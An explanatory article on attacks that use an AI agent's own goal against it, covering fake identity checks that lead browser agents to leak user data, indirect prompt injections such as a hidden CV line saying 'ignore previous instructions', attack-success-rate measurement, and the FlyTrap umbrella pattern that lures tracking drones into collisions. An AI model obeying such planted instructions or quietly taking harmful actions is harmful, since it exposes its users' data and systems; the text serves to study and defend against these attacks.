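# Attacks that use an AI agent's own objective to steer it into harm

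## Agents, objectives and the ways they are attacked

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Some attacks leave that objective unchanged and use it to lead the agent into causing harm. For example, a user asks a web agent, a language model that operates a browser, to complete an online survey. Partway through, a pop-up appears, presented as an identity check. The agent enters and submits the user's personal details so that it can continue the survey, without warning the user.

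In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied browser agents in cases like this one. The agent gave the details to the attacker because it was still trying to finish the survey for the user, and passing the false check looked like a necessary step. The attacker never told it to drop the survey.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines agents as software that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions "in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*, a term from economics. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains that economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ from their own.

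Agents that run on language models work in a loop, as *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes. The model plans a step, selects a tool such as a browser, a code shell or a payment service, runs it, and updates its record of what has happened. It repeats this until it meets the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. Tool outputs, including text written by strangers, enter the same working context as the user's request.

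### Three meanings of "objective"

"The agent's objective" can mean what the principal wants, what the designer specified, or what the system actually pursues. Rudner and Toner separate these using the example of a robot moving a mug. The designer wants the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time, without breaking anything. The designer then writes a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behaviour in a real kitchen is separate from both the designer's wishes and the expression, and people learn what it is by watching.

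A written objective may not fully capture what its writer wants. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the race. They also mention a captive dolphin whose handlers rewarded it with fish for bringing them rubbish. The dolphin hid rubbish in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, exchanging each for a fish.

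A system can end up pursuing the wrong goal even when its objective is specified correctly. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert, shown as a red blob, visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned that following the blob earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as competently and received negative reward throughout.

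Nobody was attacking that agent, but an attacker who controlled the red blob would have controlled the agent. An attacker cares about the objective the system actually pursues, even if its designer wrote down a different one. Assistants add a complication because the designer and the principal are usually different parties. A company trains the model, and a user types in the survey task.

### Agents act on cues

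The agent in the spheres experiment had only the movements of a red blob to guide it, because it could not observe the correct order directly. All agents are in this position to some degree, since they judge progress towards an objective by observable signs, or *cues*.

A thermostat is about the simplest case. Its owner wants a warm room, but the device responds to the temperature at its sensor. A lamp placed beside the sensor will turn the heating off while the room is still cold, and an ice pack will keep the boiler running all night. In both cases the thermostat is working correctly and its setting hasn't changed.

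A tracking drone uses a camera image where the thermostat uses a sensor. Its software draws a box around the person it is following, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that the drone moves closer when the box shrinks.

For a browser agent, the cues are a page's code and how it looks on screen. When a form accepts an entry and moves on to the next page, that is a sign that the survey is advancing. A forged identity check can give the same sign as a real one. More or better cues make forgery harder (a second thermometer across the room would defeat the lamp), but the agent would still be acting on cues rather than on the conditions they are meant to indicate.

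### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes these ideas mathematically. It trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the results with numbers. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) give the standard formulation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, which for a drone would include its position and speed and those of everything nearby. The agent takes an *action*. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the move. The agent's rule for choosing is its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward over a whole run, and the aim is to find the best policy of all:

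$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here π is a policy, π* is the best policy, and "arg max" selects the policy that makes the bracketed quantity largest on average. Moves are numbered from zero to T, so r_0 is the reward for the first move and r_T is the reward for the last. The symbol 𝔼 is an average over the runs that the policy could produce, which vary because both the policy and the world involve chance. Each reward depends on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed.

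The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or a reward of 10 three steps later. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, so the agent does better to wait. With γ at 0.7, it is worth about 3.4, so the agent does better to take the 5. An attacker who wants to bait such an agent therefore has to consider when a reward arrives as well as how big it is.

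So far we have assumed that the policy reads the state itself, but real agents usually can't. They receive an *observation*, which depends on the state but may not reveal all of it, and the policy maps observations to actions. The observation is the formal version of the cue discussed earlier. An attacker can interfere with what the agent observes, with how the world responds to its actions, or with the reward. Tampering with rewards works mainly while the agent is still learning from them. The agent in the spheres experiment had finished training, so bad rewards did not stop it from following the red blob.

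### How assistants learn to help and to refuse

No one can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers can have the system learn a reward from human judgements. People compare two outputs, and the system learns to predict which one they will prefer. In an early experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of comparisons between pairs of videos. Other early work used human ratings to train a system to summarise text.

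Developers also train assistants to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that the models in ChatGPT were traditionally trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This works well for openly malicious requests but poorly when the intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a party or someone building a bomb. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training the model to be as helpful as it can within safety constraints, so it might answer such a question in general terms.

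Under either approach, training pushes the assistant both to be useful and to avoid harm. Each gives an attacker something to work with.

### Jailbreaks, injections and what the attacker knows

A *jailbreak* is a request built to make a model produce what its rules forbid. NIST classes it as a direct attack, meaning that the attacker is the user. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the user is normally the victim, and the attacker places instructions in content the agent will read while it works, such as a web page, an email or a code file. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. The attacker has added a line to a project's description telling the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. If the assistant treats that line as part of its instructions, it runs the program.

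OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. One example is a chatty email about restructuring materials that asks the reader to look up an employee's name and address, and mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a "compliance" system. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, which is much harder than filtering out suspicious strings of text. The pop-up in the survey resembles social engineering even more closely, since it need not address the AI at all.

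Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data, and can calculate which change to an input will shift the output most. A *black-box* attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls everything in between *gray-box*. White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what most attackers can do. Xie and colleagues ran white-box tests on a drone they had built and black-box tests on three commercial models.

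### Why success rates rarely compare

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. These rates do not share a common scale. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed well-cited jailbreak studies and concluded that such rates often don't support the comparisons people draw from them.

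Studies define a successful attack differently. Wu and colleagues count a success when the agent's planning component logs the harmful action, such as typing a test card number into the attacker's field. Their average success rate was 67.5% across five browser frameworks, all running the older model GPT-4o. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, held a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply to the user for the attack to count as a success. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. We can't conclude from these results that social engineering works many times better than injection, because the two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success.

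The choice of denominator also affected the reported success rate. Dziemian and colleagues divided 8,648 successes by roughly 272,000 attempts, many of them exploratory, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging would have given 12.8%.

The number of tries matters at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%, because the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 independent tries. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that injections against a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment,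 200 attempts produced no successes.

A person, or more often another model, has to judge whether each attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Some of the test requests are also faulty because they don't ask for anything harmful. One widely used set of harmful prompts includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps.

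Low attack success rates need the same care. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, a later model, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported, and Anthropic found its largest agentic-safety gains over Opus 4.8 in resistance to prompt injection. This is real progress, so rates measured on 2025 models are a poor guide to current ones. But small evaluations leave wide margins of error, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes about the field in general. If those 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

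Attack success rates are most informative when one team changes only one thing between tests. Anthropic ran the same automated attacker, with 100 attempts per environment, against Claude Opus 4.5 with and without improved browser safeguards. The rate was 8.0% without the improved safeguards and 1.4% with them, so the safeguards probably explain the drop.

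## When an attack uses the agent's objective and when it replaces it

The fake identity check in the survey example worked because the agent was trying to finish the survey. The attacker could instead have hidden text in the page telling the agent to forget the survey and send the user's details to a certain address. The user would lose the same information, but this attack would not rely on the agent's goal of finishing the survey.

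The fake check is a case of *exploiting the objective*. An attack does this when three conditions hold:

1. The agent keeps the objective it already had.
2. Its pursuit of that objective causes the harm.
3. The attacker set up the circumstances in order to make that pursuit harmful.

The hidden line *replaces the objective* rather than using it, because an agent that obeys the line stops working on the survey and pursues the attacker's goal. Security researchers also call this goal hijacking.

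Jamming a drone's motors doesn't qualify either. The drone's objective stays the same, but its tracking plays no part in the crash. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), by contrast, the agents' own effort at the task did the damage. Fact-checking agents received poisoned search results containing false references and kept checking the claim, and those that chased references most persistently went deepest into the trap. DeepSeek-V3 followed the chains of references a long way despite its uncertainty, while Claude 3.5 tended to notice that something was wrong and fall back on what it already knew.

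An accident is not an attack of this kind, because no attacker set it up. The agent that followed the red blob to the wrong spheres kept its objective and did badly by pursuing it, but nobody had placed the blob there to hurt the agent.

It is often hard to establish that an agent kept its objective. An agent that types a user's details into a false form may have been trying to finish a survey and misjudged the form, or it may have been competently trying to give the details away. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle which goal an agent had. Many combinations of a goal and a way of planning produce the same policy, and preferring simple combinations does not reliably identify the true one. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help. A report that an agent kept its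 objective therefore relies on something besides the agent's actions, such as the task on record, its written plan or an assumption about what its training produced.

### Changing the objective and keeping the bait

The definition suggests an experiment. Give the agent a different objective, leave the attacker's input exactly as it was, and see whether the attack still works. If x is the attacker's input, g the original objective and g′ the substitute, the quantity of interest is

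$$D = P(\text{harm} \mid x, g) - P(\text{harm} \mid x, g')$$

Suppose the fake identity check gets the user's details in 60% of runs when the agent's task is to complete the survey, and in 10% when its task is to describe the page's layout. D is 50 percentage points. If the hidden command gets the details in 40% of runs under both tasks, D is zero, and the survey task contributed nothing to the attack.

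The substitute objective must still lead the agent to the bait, since an agent with no reason to open the page will be safe from anything on it. It also must not call for the harmful action itself. Trying several substitutes reduces the risk that the result depends on one odd choice. Experiments that vary how closely a phishing page fits the user's task come close to this design.

A large D does not by itself prove that an attack uses the agent's objective. To change the objective of a learned game player, researchers have to train a new network, and an attack tuned to the old network might fail on the new one for reasons unrelated to the objective. The test isolates the effect of the objective better in a language model, because a user can change the model's task without changing the network.

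### The enchanting attack

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) steered game-playing agents to places the attacker chose. They described this as luring and called their method the *enchanting attack*. They tested it on five Atari games, with agents that chose their moves from the images on the screen.

The attacker starts with a picture of the game state they want to reach and a model that predicts future frames from a sequence of moves. A planning program samples 2,000 sequences and ranks them by how close the predicted ending is to the target. It keeps the best 400, generates new sequences like them, and repeats. The attacker then adds a small perturbation to the image the agent sees, calculated to make it choose the first move of the best plan. After the agent moves, the attacker plans again from the new position.

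Lin and colleagues generated targets at random to avoid favouring convenient ones. They paused a game, played random moves from that point, and used the resulting game state as the target. Within 40 steps, the attack reached its target more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

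This procedure does not rely on the agent trying to win. The attacker's program does the planning, the perturbations force each move, and a random target has no particular connection with a high score. The attacker also gives the agent no false evidence about where its goal is, so this is not a lure in the sense used here.

The same paper contains an attack that does draw on the agent's preferences. In Pong, the paddle's direction matters a great deal when the ball is close and hardly at all when it is far away. The attacker measures the gap between the agent's most and least preferred moves and perturbs the image only when the gap is large. On average, perturbing only a quarter of the frames this way did as much damage as perturbing all of them. The attacker uses knowledge of the agent's objective to choose when to attack, but does harm by making the agent act against its preferences rather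 than by exploiting the objective.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave Pong agents a new goal. They trained a second network to perturb the screen so that the victim would hit the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not this won points. Without the attack, agents trained to win hit this target about 100 times over 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained only to hit it. The researchers never altered the victim's network, but its original objective no longer determined where the ball went. They treated the two networks together as one agent with the attacker's reward, which is a fair description of the result.

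### Commands, requests, bribes and decoys

An injection that says "ignore your instructions" is fairly easy to classify as replacing the agent's objective. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A model that follows instructions in the CV might well obey this command even if the recruiter had asked for a translation. A candidate who invents a qualification, by contrast, exploits the model's objective, because the lie relies on the model looking for qualifications.

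Perturbed images can disrupt an agent regardless of its objective, or they can exploit that objective. An image that makes a classifier mislabel a picture only disrupts it, and many attacks on game-playing agents are similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) defines *high-sensitivity directions* as small changes to the input that sharply reduce an agent's score, although random changes of the same size barely affect it. Korkmaz found that, in several cases, the directions for one game were correlated with those for another. Switching games changes much more than the objective, so this is only a rough version of the counterfactual test, but a weakness that persists across games can't depend much on the original goal. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reported that perturbations also transfer between agents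 trained with different algorithms. The image that shrinks a tracking drone's bounding box may rely on the same weaknesses in image recognition, but it still exploits the objective, because the drone flies closer to maintain its distance from a target that appears farther away.

A malicious user's plain request is harder to classify. If someone asks an assistant to write a threatening letter and it complies, its trained tendency to help caused the harm, since an assistant without that tendency would not have written the letter. But the user only gave it a harmful task, so this is better described as misuse. The attack does use the assistant's objective when the user builds a false setting in which the harmful answer looks like the helpful one, because the user is then arranging circumstances so that an aim the assistant already has leads to harm.

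An attacker can exploit an agent's objective without deceiving the agent. For example, a bribe meets all three conditions when the attacker delivers the promised reward. If a fraudster gives a reward-seeking agent real reward for leaving a door unlocked, the agent goes on seeking reward and believes nothing false. An agent that sought something else would ignore the reward.

Defenders use the same mechanism when they set decoys for intruders. *AgentLSD* (2026) is a framework for planting traps in the path of AI agents that work on security challenges. Each challenge can run with or without a given trap while the intended solution stays the same, and this matched control lets researchers attribute a change in behaviour to the trap. The counterfactual test adds a control for the objective, which would show whether the trap caught the agent because of what it was looking for. If so, the decoy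 exploits the intruder's objective and harms whoever sent the intruder. The definition covers this case because it describes how an attack works, regardless of who is in the right.

### Google DeepMind's six categories of trap

*AI Agent Traps*, published in March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, catalogues a broad range of attacks that work through an agent's surroundings. It defines an agent trap as content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an AI agent that visits it. The paper sorts traps by the part of the system they target, so most of its categories include both attacks that exploit the agent's objective and attacks that replace it.

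| Category and target | Example | Relation to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection (perception) | Commands hidden in a page's code | Usually replaces it |
| Semantic manipulation (reasoning) | Slanted wording in a source that the agent must summarise | Often exploits it |
| Cognitive state (memory and learning) | Invented facts in a database that the agent consults | Exploits it when the agent needs the facts for its task; corrupted examples or rewards can replace it |
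| Behavioural control (action) | Commands to send private data to the attacker | Usually replaces it, unless the command poses as part of the task |
| Systemic (groups of agents) | A signal that sends many agents after one scarce resource | Exploits it in this example; others vary |
| Human-in-the-loop (the overseer) | Output that wears down the person approving the agent's actions | Depends on how the attacker gained control of the agent |

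The congestion trap in the systemic row is the clearest case of exploitation. An attacker announces an empty road or a cheap, high-quality stock, and agents with similar goals all go for it at once. Each agent acts sensibly given its goal, but together they cause the jam. The attack would not work on agents with other goals.

Semantic manipulation is more mixed than its row suggests. If a shopping agent reads that a product is "the industry-standard solution", it may buy the product because it is looking for a good one. But Franklin and colleagues also cite Ben-Zion and colleagues, who found that shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. The stories had nothing to do with the shopping, so this looks like a general bias that might well appear in other tasks too.

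Within behavioural control, the wording of the command determines whether an attack uses the agent's objective or replaces it. Shapira and colleagues, also cited in the catalogue, presented malicious commands as helpful guidance for the agent's current task and succeeded more than 80% of the time on each of five agents. An agent that follows such guidance may still be trying to finish its task. The catalogue groups this attack with direct orders to hand over data, but teaching agents to ignore changes of goal would probably help less against false guidance than against direct orders.

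The evidence is also thinner for some categories than for others. The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical, although Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*.

### Does every attack use the goal?

A sceptic might object that the definition covers every attack. A system without goals would not act, so any attack that gets an agent to act must use its goal-seeking in some way. Even the hidden line in the CV works only because developers trained the model to follow instructions.

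This is true, but attacks still differ in how much they depend on the agent's objective. The enchanting attack reached random targets, and agents trained on different games share some weaknesses to perturbed images. The congestion trap, by contrast, works only on agents that are trying to use the road. The counterfactual test can distinguish these cases, unlike a definition that covers every attack.

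The objection does show that the answer depends on how we describe the objective. If a model's real objective is to obey any order it reads, the CV injection exploits that objective perfectly. This description may be nearly true of some models, and the objective that matters is the one the system actually pursues. Researchers therefore have to state the objective before they run the test. For assistants, the useful choices are the task that the principal set and standing aims from training, such as helpfulness and caution. If we choose the task and then change it, the hidden command still works but the fake identity check mostly doesn't. The distinction matters in practice because teaching a model to disregard orders in web pages doesn't protect it from a forged form that gives no orders.

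Some attacks also combine the two methods. *WebTrap* (2026) describes an attack on browser agents that places three pieces of text along the agent's route through a website. The early text keeps the agent moving in a way that fits its task, and later text introduces the attacker's goal. The test should apply to each stage separately, because a single label for the whole attack would hide this difference. D can also take any value between its extremes, so it makes more sense to report how far an attack depends on the objective than to give a yes or no.

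### Is it only the cue?

The opposite objection is that attackers never exploit an objective. They shrink a box or forge a form, which changes a cue the agent relies on but leaves its goal untouched. On this view, the problem is bad measurement, and better sensors would solve it.

Work on Goodhart's law helps to show when an attack uses an agent's objective and when it replaces it. Loosely stated, the law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a goal and its proxy can fail when someone can act only on the proxy. Three need no opponent: selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, extreme scores may lie outside the range where the measure worked, and intervening in the world can break the causal link between measure and goal. In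 the fourth, *adversarial Goodhart*, another party with different goals causes the failure, often because it knows which proxy is in use.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, puts a simple model of this in terms of a victim V and an opponent O:

$$M_V = G_V + X \qquad\qquad M_O = G_O \cdot X$$

G is what each party wants, and M is the measure it selects on. Suppose the victim is a shopping agent choosing a seller. G_V is how good the seller really is, M_V is the seller's rating, and X is the error in that rating. G_O is how much the attacker gains if the agent picks that seller. The attacker favours cases where G_O times X is large, so it inflates the ratings of its own shops or lowers those of its rivals.

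If X averages zero, M_O is uncorrelated with the attacker's gain across all sellers. When the agent narrows its search to sellers with high ratings, X tends to be positive, because those ratings are high partly due to error. M_O then becomes positively correlated with the attacker's gain. For example, if G_V, G_O and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread, and the agent keeps the top tenth of sellers by rating, the correlation rises from zero to about 0.85.

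The false ratings existed before the agent arrived, but they didn't benefit the attacker until something used them to make a choice, which is why Manheim calls the opponent's measure "purely parasitic". The forged cue directs the agent's effort, but the agent makes that effort because it is pursuing its goal.

Some attacks don't involve a false cue. Manheim mentions electricity markets in which a program sets prices by a known method. An owner of power plants can schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour. Enron did this legally, and its plants really were offline. Manheim also separates traders who make real purchases to set off other people's trading programs from traders who post orders and cancel them at once, since only the cancelled orders are false evidence. In a further category, *goal co-option*, the opponent controls the system that the victim runs on and can rewrite the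 victim's reward or output. This category anticipates the distinction between exploiting an objective and replacing it, although an injection can replace a goal without control of the system.

The objection still holds for many defences. The size of a box would not affect a drone that measured distance properly. But no sensor will help against a bribe that involves no deception, because the agent has measured everything correctly.

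*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial Goodhart" in a second sense, for a trained model that manipulates its own proxy, with no outside attacker.

### The confused deputy

A related idea in computer security appears in Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

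The compiler was doing its normal job with authority from two sources, the user and its own permission. It could not indicate which one it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing records.

A confused deputy misuses its authority, whereas the definition above concerns the agent's goals, so an attack can fit one description without the other. The compiler's case fits both, assuming the user meant to do damage. Luring a drone into a net uses the drone's objective but doesn't misuse anyone's permissions. An injection that makes an agent email its user's files to a stranger relies on the agent's access to those files, and Franklin and colleagues class it as a confused-deputy attack, but it replaces the agent's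 objective.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they process instructions and data as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them. David C's article therefore recommends limiting what a confused model can do. One simple rule is that while a model handles a party's text, it should have only that party's privileges.

This rule would have stopped the survey agent from giving the user's details to a stranger's pop-up. Applied strictly, it would also stop the agent from entering them in the real survey, which strangers wrote too. Similarly, a shopping agent that pays a fraudulent shop is using its right to spend money on purchases for the purpose the user intended. A capability limited to approved sellers would prevent the payment, but only if someone had already worked out which sellers were honest.

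## Lures that give an agent false signs of its target

A *lure* is false evidence about where an agent's goal is or how far away it is. The clearest example is FlyTrap, in which Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to draw drones towards the person they were tracking.

A lure works only if the agent continues its task. If an attack makes a drone lose its target, the drone stops following and its operator can select the target again. A lured drone keeps following until it is close enough for someone to net or hit it. FlyTrap falsifies only the distance to the target, whereas *Banshee* (2026), a later attack, uses sound to make a drone's tracker switch to a different target. False obstacles that stop self-driving cars exploit the agent's caution instead of its pursuit of a goal.

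### How a tracking drone keeps its distance

Most camera-based tracking drones judge distance by the size of a box on the screen. The loop runs like this in the drone that Xie and colleagues built:

1. The operator draws a box around a person in the camera image. The drone stores this image as a template and records the size of the box.
2. In each new frame, a neural network searches the area around the person's last position for something that matches the template. It proposes several boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a confidence score, and the drone takes the one with the highest score.
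3. If that score is too low, the drone ignores the box.
4. Otherwise, the drone turns or shifts to bring the box back to the centre of the image.
5. It flies forward if the box is smaller than the original and backward if it is larger, until the sizes match.

The drone never measures distance in this loop. It relies on perspective:

$$p = \frac{f \cdot s}{d}$$

Here p is an object's height in the image, s is its real height, d is its distance from the camera and f is the camera's focal length. If s stays the same, a drone that keeps p constant also keeps d constant.

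Suppose the operator selects a person when the drone is 12 metres away, and the tracker's box around the person is 120 pixels tall. The person opens the umbrella, and the tracker puts its box around a patch of the pattern half as tall as the person. From 12 metres the patch is 60 pixels tall, which is how tall the person would look from 24 metres, so the drone flies forward. At 6 metres the patch is 120 pixels tall, the same as the original box, so the drone settles there, at half the distance its operator chose.

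Xie and colleagues derive the general rule:

$$d = \lambda \, r \, d_0$$

Here d₀ is the starting distance, r is the box's height divided by the umbrella's, and λ is the umbrella's height divided by the person's. If the umbrella is two-thirds as tall as the person and the box is half as tall as the umbrella, a drone that starts 12 metres away settles 4 metres away.

In these examples, "half" means half the height. If the box had half the *area* instead, its sides would be about 71% as long, and a drone that starts at 12 metres would settle at about 8.5 metres.

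### Why a shrinking box can end in a collision

If the tracker stays on the same patch, the drone stops at a fixed distance. For the drone to come all the way in, the patch has to get smaller as it approaches. Suppose the tracker switches at 6 metres to a patch half as tall as the last one. The box drops back to 60 pixels, so the drone moves in to a distance of 3 metres. If the same thing happens there, it moves in to 1.5 metres, and so on.

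In general, the drone keeps advancing as long as

$$\frac{s(d)}{d} < \frac{s_h}{d_0}$$

where s(d) is the real height of the patch that the tracker follows from distance d, and s_h is the person's height. If s(d) shrinks at least as fast as d, the left side never catches up with the right, and the drone has no distance at which to stop.

This is possible because a camera picks up finer detail at close range, so a pattern can give the tracker a smaller match each time the drone gets nearer. Xie and colleagues made such patterns by optimising them against known tracking models over a series of simulated distances, a method they call *progressive distance-pulling*.

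### FlyTrap on video and on real drones

In the first tests, the researchers filmed four people outdoors from above, digitally added the umbrella patterns to the footage and ran four tracking models on it. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay entirely within the umbrella, its confidence score was high enough and its area was below a set fraction of the umbrella's. The final score averages results over many settings of the confidence and area thresholds, from lenient to very strict, so it does not predict how many drones would be caught.

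For comparison, they tried an umbrella printed with a small photograph of the person the drone was tracking, a lure that requires no knowledge of machine learning.

| Footage | Printed photograph | Progressive FlyTrap pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same person and place as in the design footage | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

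The photograph slightly outscored the 33.9% average of a FlyTrap pattern without the progressive design, and on one of the four trackers it also beat the progressive pattern. But it worked much worse when the person or place changed, so an attacker would need to prepare it for a particular person and place. By adding further constraints to the pattern, Xie and colleagues also reduced how often published detectors of such attacks raised alarms, while lowering the score only a little.

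The researchers then had umbrellas printed and tested them on their own drone, with full knowledge of its tracking model. For safety and to make distances easier to measure, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the box returned to its original size. They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres.

The drone came within half a metre of the umbrella, close enough to count as a crash, in every run with the progressive patterns and in none without them. This is good evidence that the shrinking box removes the stopping point. The paper also reports that every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every run, but this is less impressive because some runs began inside that range. A hand-held drone also has no momentum and can't overshoot or brake late, so the tests show where the tracking loop would come to rest,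 but not how well a drone would fly there.

Three commercial drones did fly, ten times each, and the researchers had no access to their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net gun) | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started in range | Started in range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started in range | Started in range | 80% |

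During one attack on the Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen showed the tracking box jump to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. In separate demonstrations, the researchers shot a net over a Mini 4 Pro and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

With ten flights per drone, six successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it did not have the progressive design. Its pattern looks like a standing person, which may be why it worked on unfamiliar trackers. In the digital tests, patterns without the progressive design averaged 13.1% on trackers they were not designed for, compared with 4.0% for progressive patterns.

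The crashes of the commercial drones do not confirm the step-by-step approach seen with the carried drone. The Neo and HoverAir started only 2 metres away and rushed to catch up with a target that appeared to have shrunk. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two light drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking results.

Two controls ruled out some simpler explanations. A plain black umbrella, which hides the person just as well, got no reaction from any of the commercial drones in ten repeated tests. Another patterned umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed. The pattern itself must therefore have caused the approach. This kind of matched control changes the bait and keeps the objective, so it complements the counterfactual test, which keeps the bait and changes the objective.

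In at least one video, the tracker also stayed on the umbrella when a person walked past. The tracker searches only near its last bounding box, and when the passer-by entered that area, the umbrella's pattern still got the higher confidence score.

### Vision, size or objective

The attack worked partly because the vision model matched a patch of printed fabric to a stored image of a person. A tracker that never made this mistake would not respond to the pattern. But the size rule can fail even when the box is right. The rule assumes that the object in the box keeps its real size, and an attacker only needs to break that assumption. If the person crouches and the box becomes half as tall, the same calculation would again send the drone from 12 metres to 6.

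The specified objective is also at fault. The operator wants the drone to film from 12 metres and come back undamaged, but the controller is only designed to keep the box at its original size and in the centre of the image. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, comments that the drone isn't malfunctioning and does what its makers designed it to do, which is true of the controller but not of the tracker. A rule against flying within 5 metres of anything would have prevented the collisions without any improvement in vision, but the drone would need a way to measure that distance and could still have come within range of a net gun.

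A second measurement of distance would expose the lure. When the box halves in height, its size implies that the person is 24 metres away, but a pair of cameras comparing two views would still measure the umbrella at 12 metres. If the controller approached only when both measurements increased, the drone would stay where it was, yet it would still follow a person who really walked away. However, it would also pause whenever the second measurement failed. DJI specifies that the paired cameras on the Mini 4 Pro need adequate light and surfaces with visible patterns.

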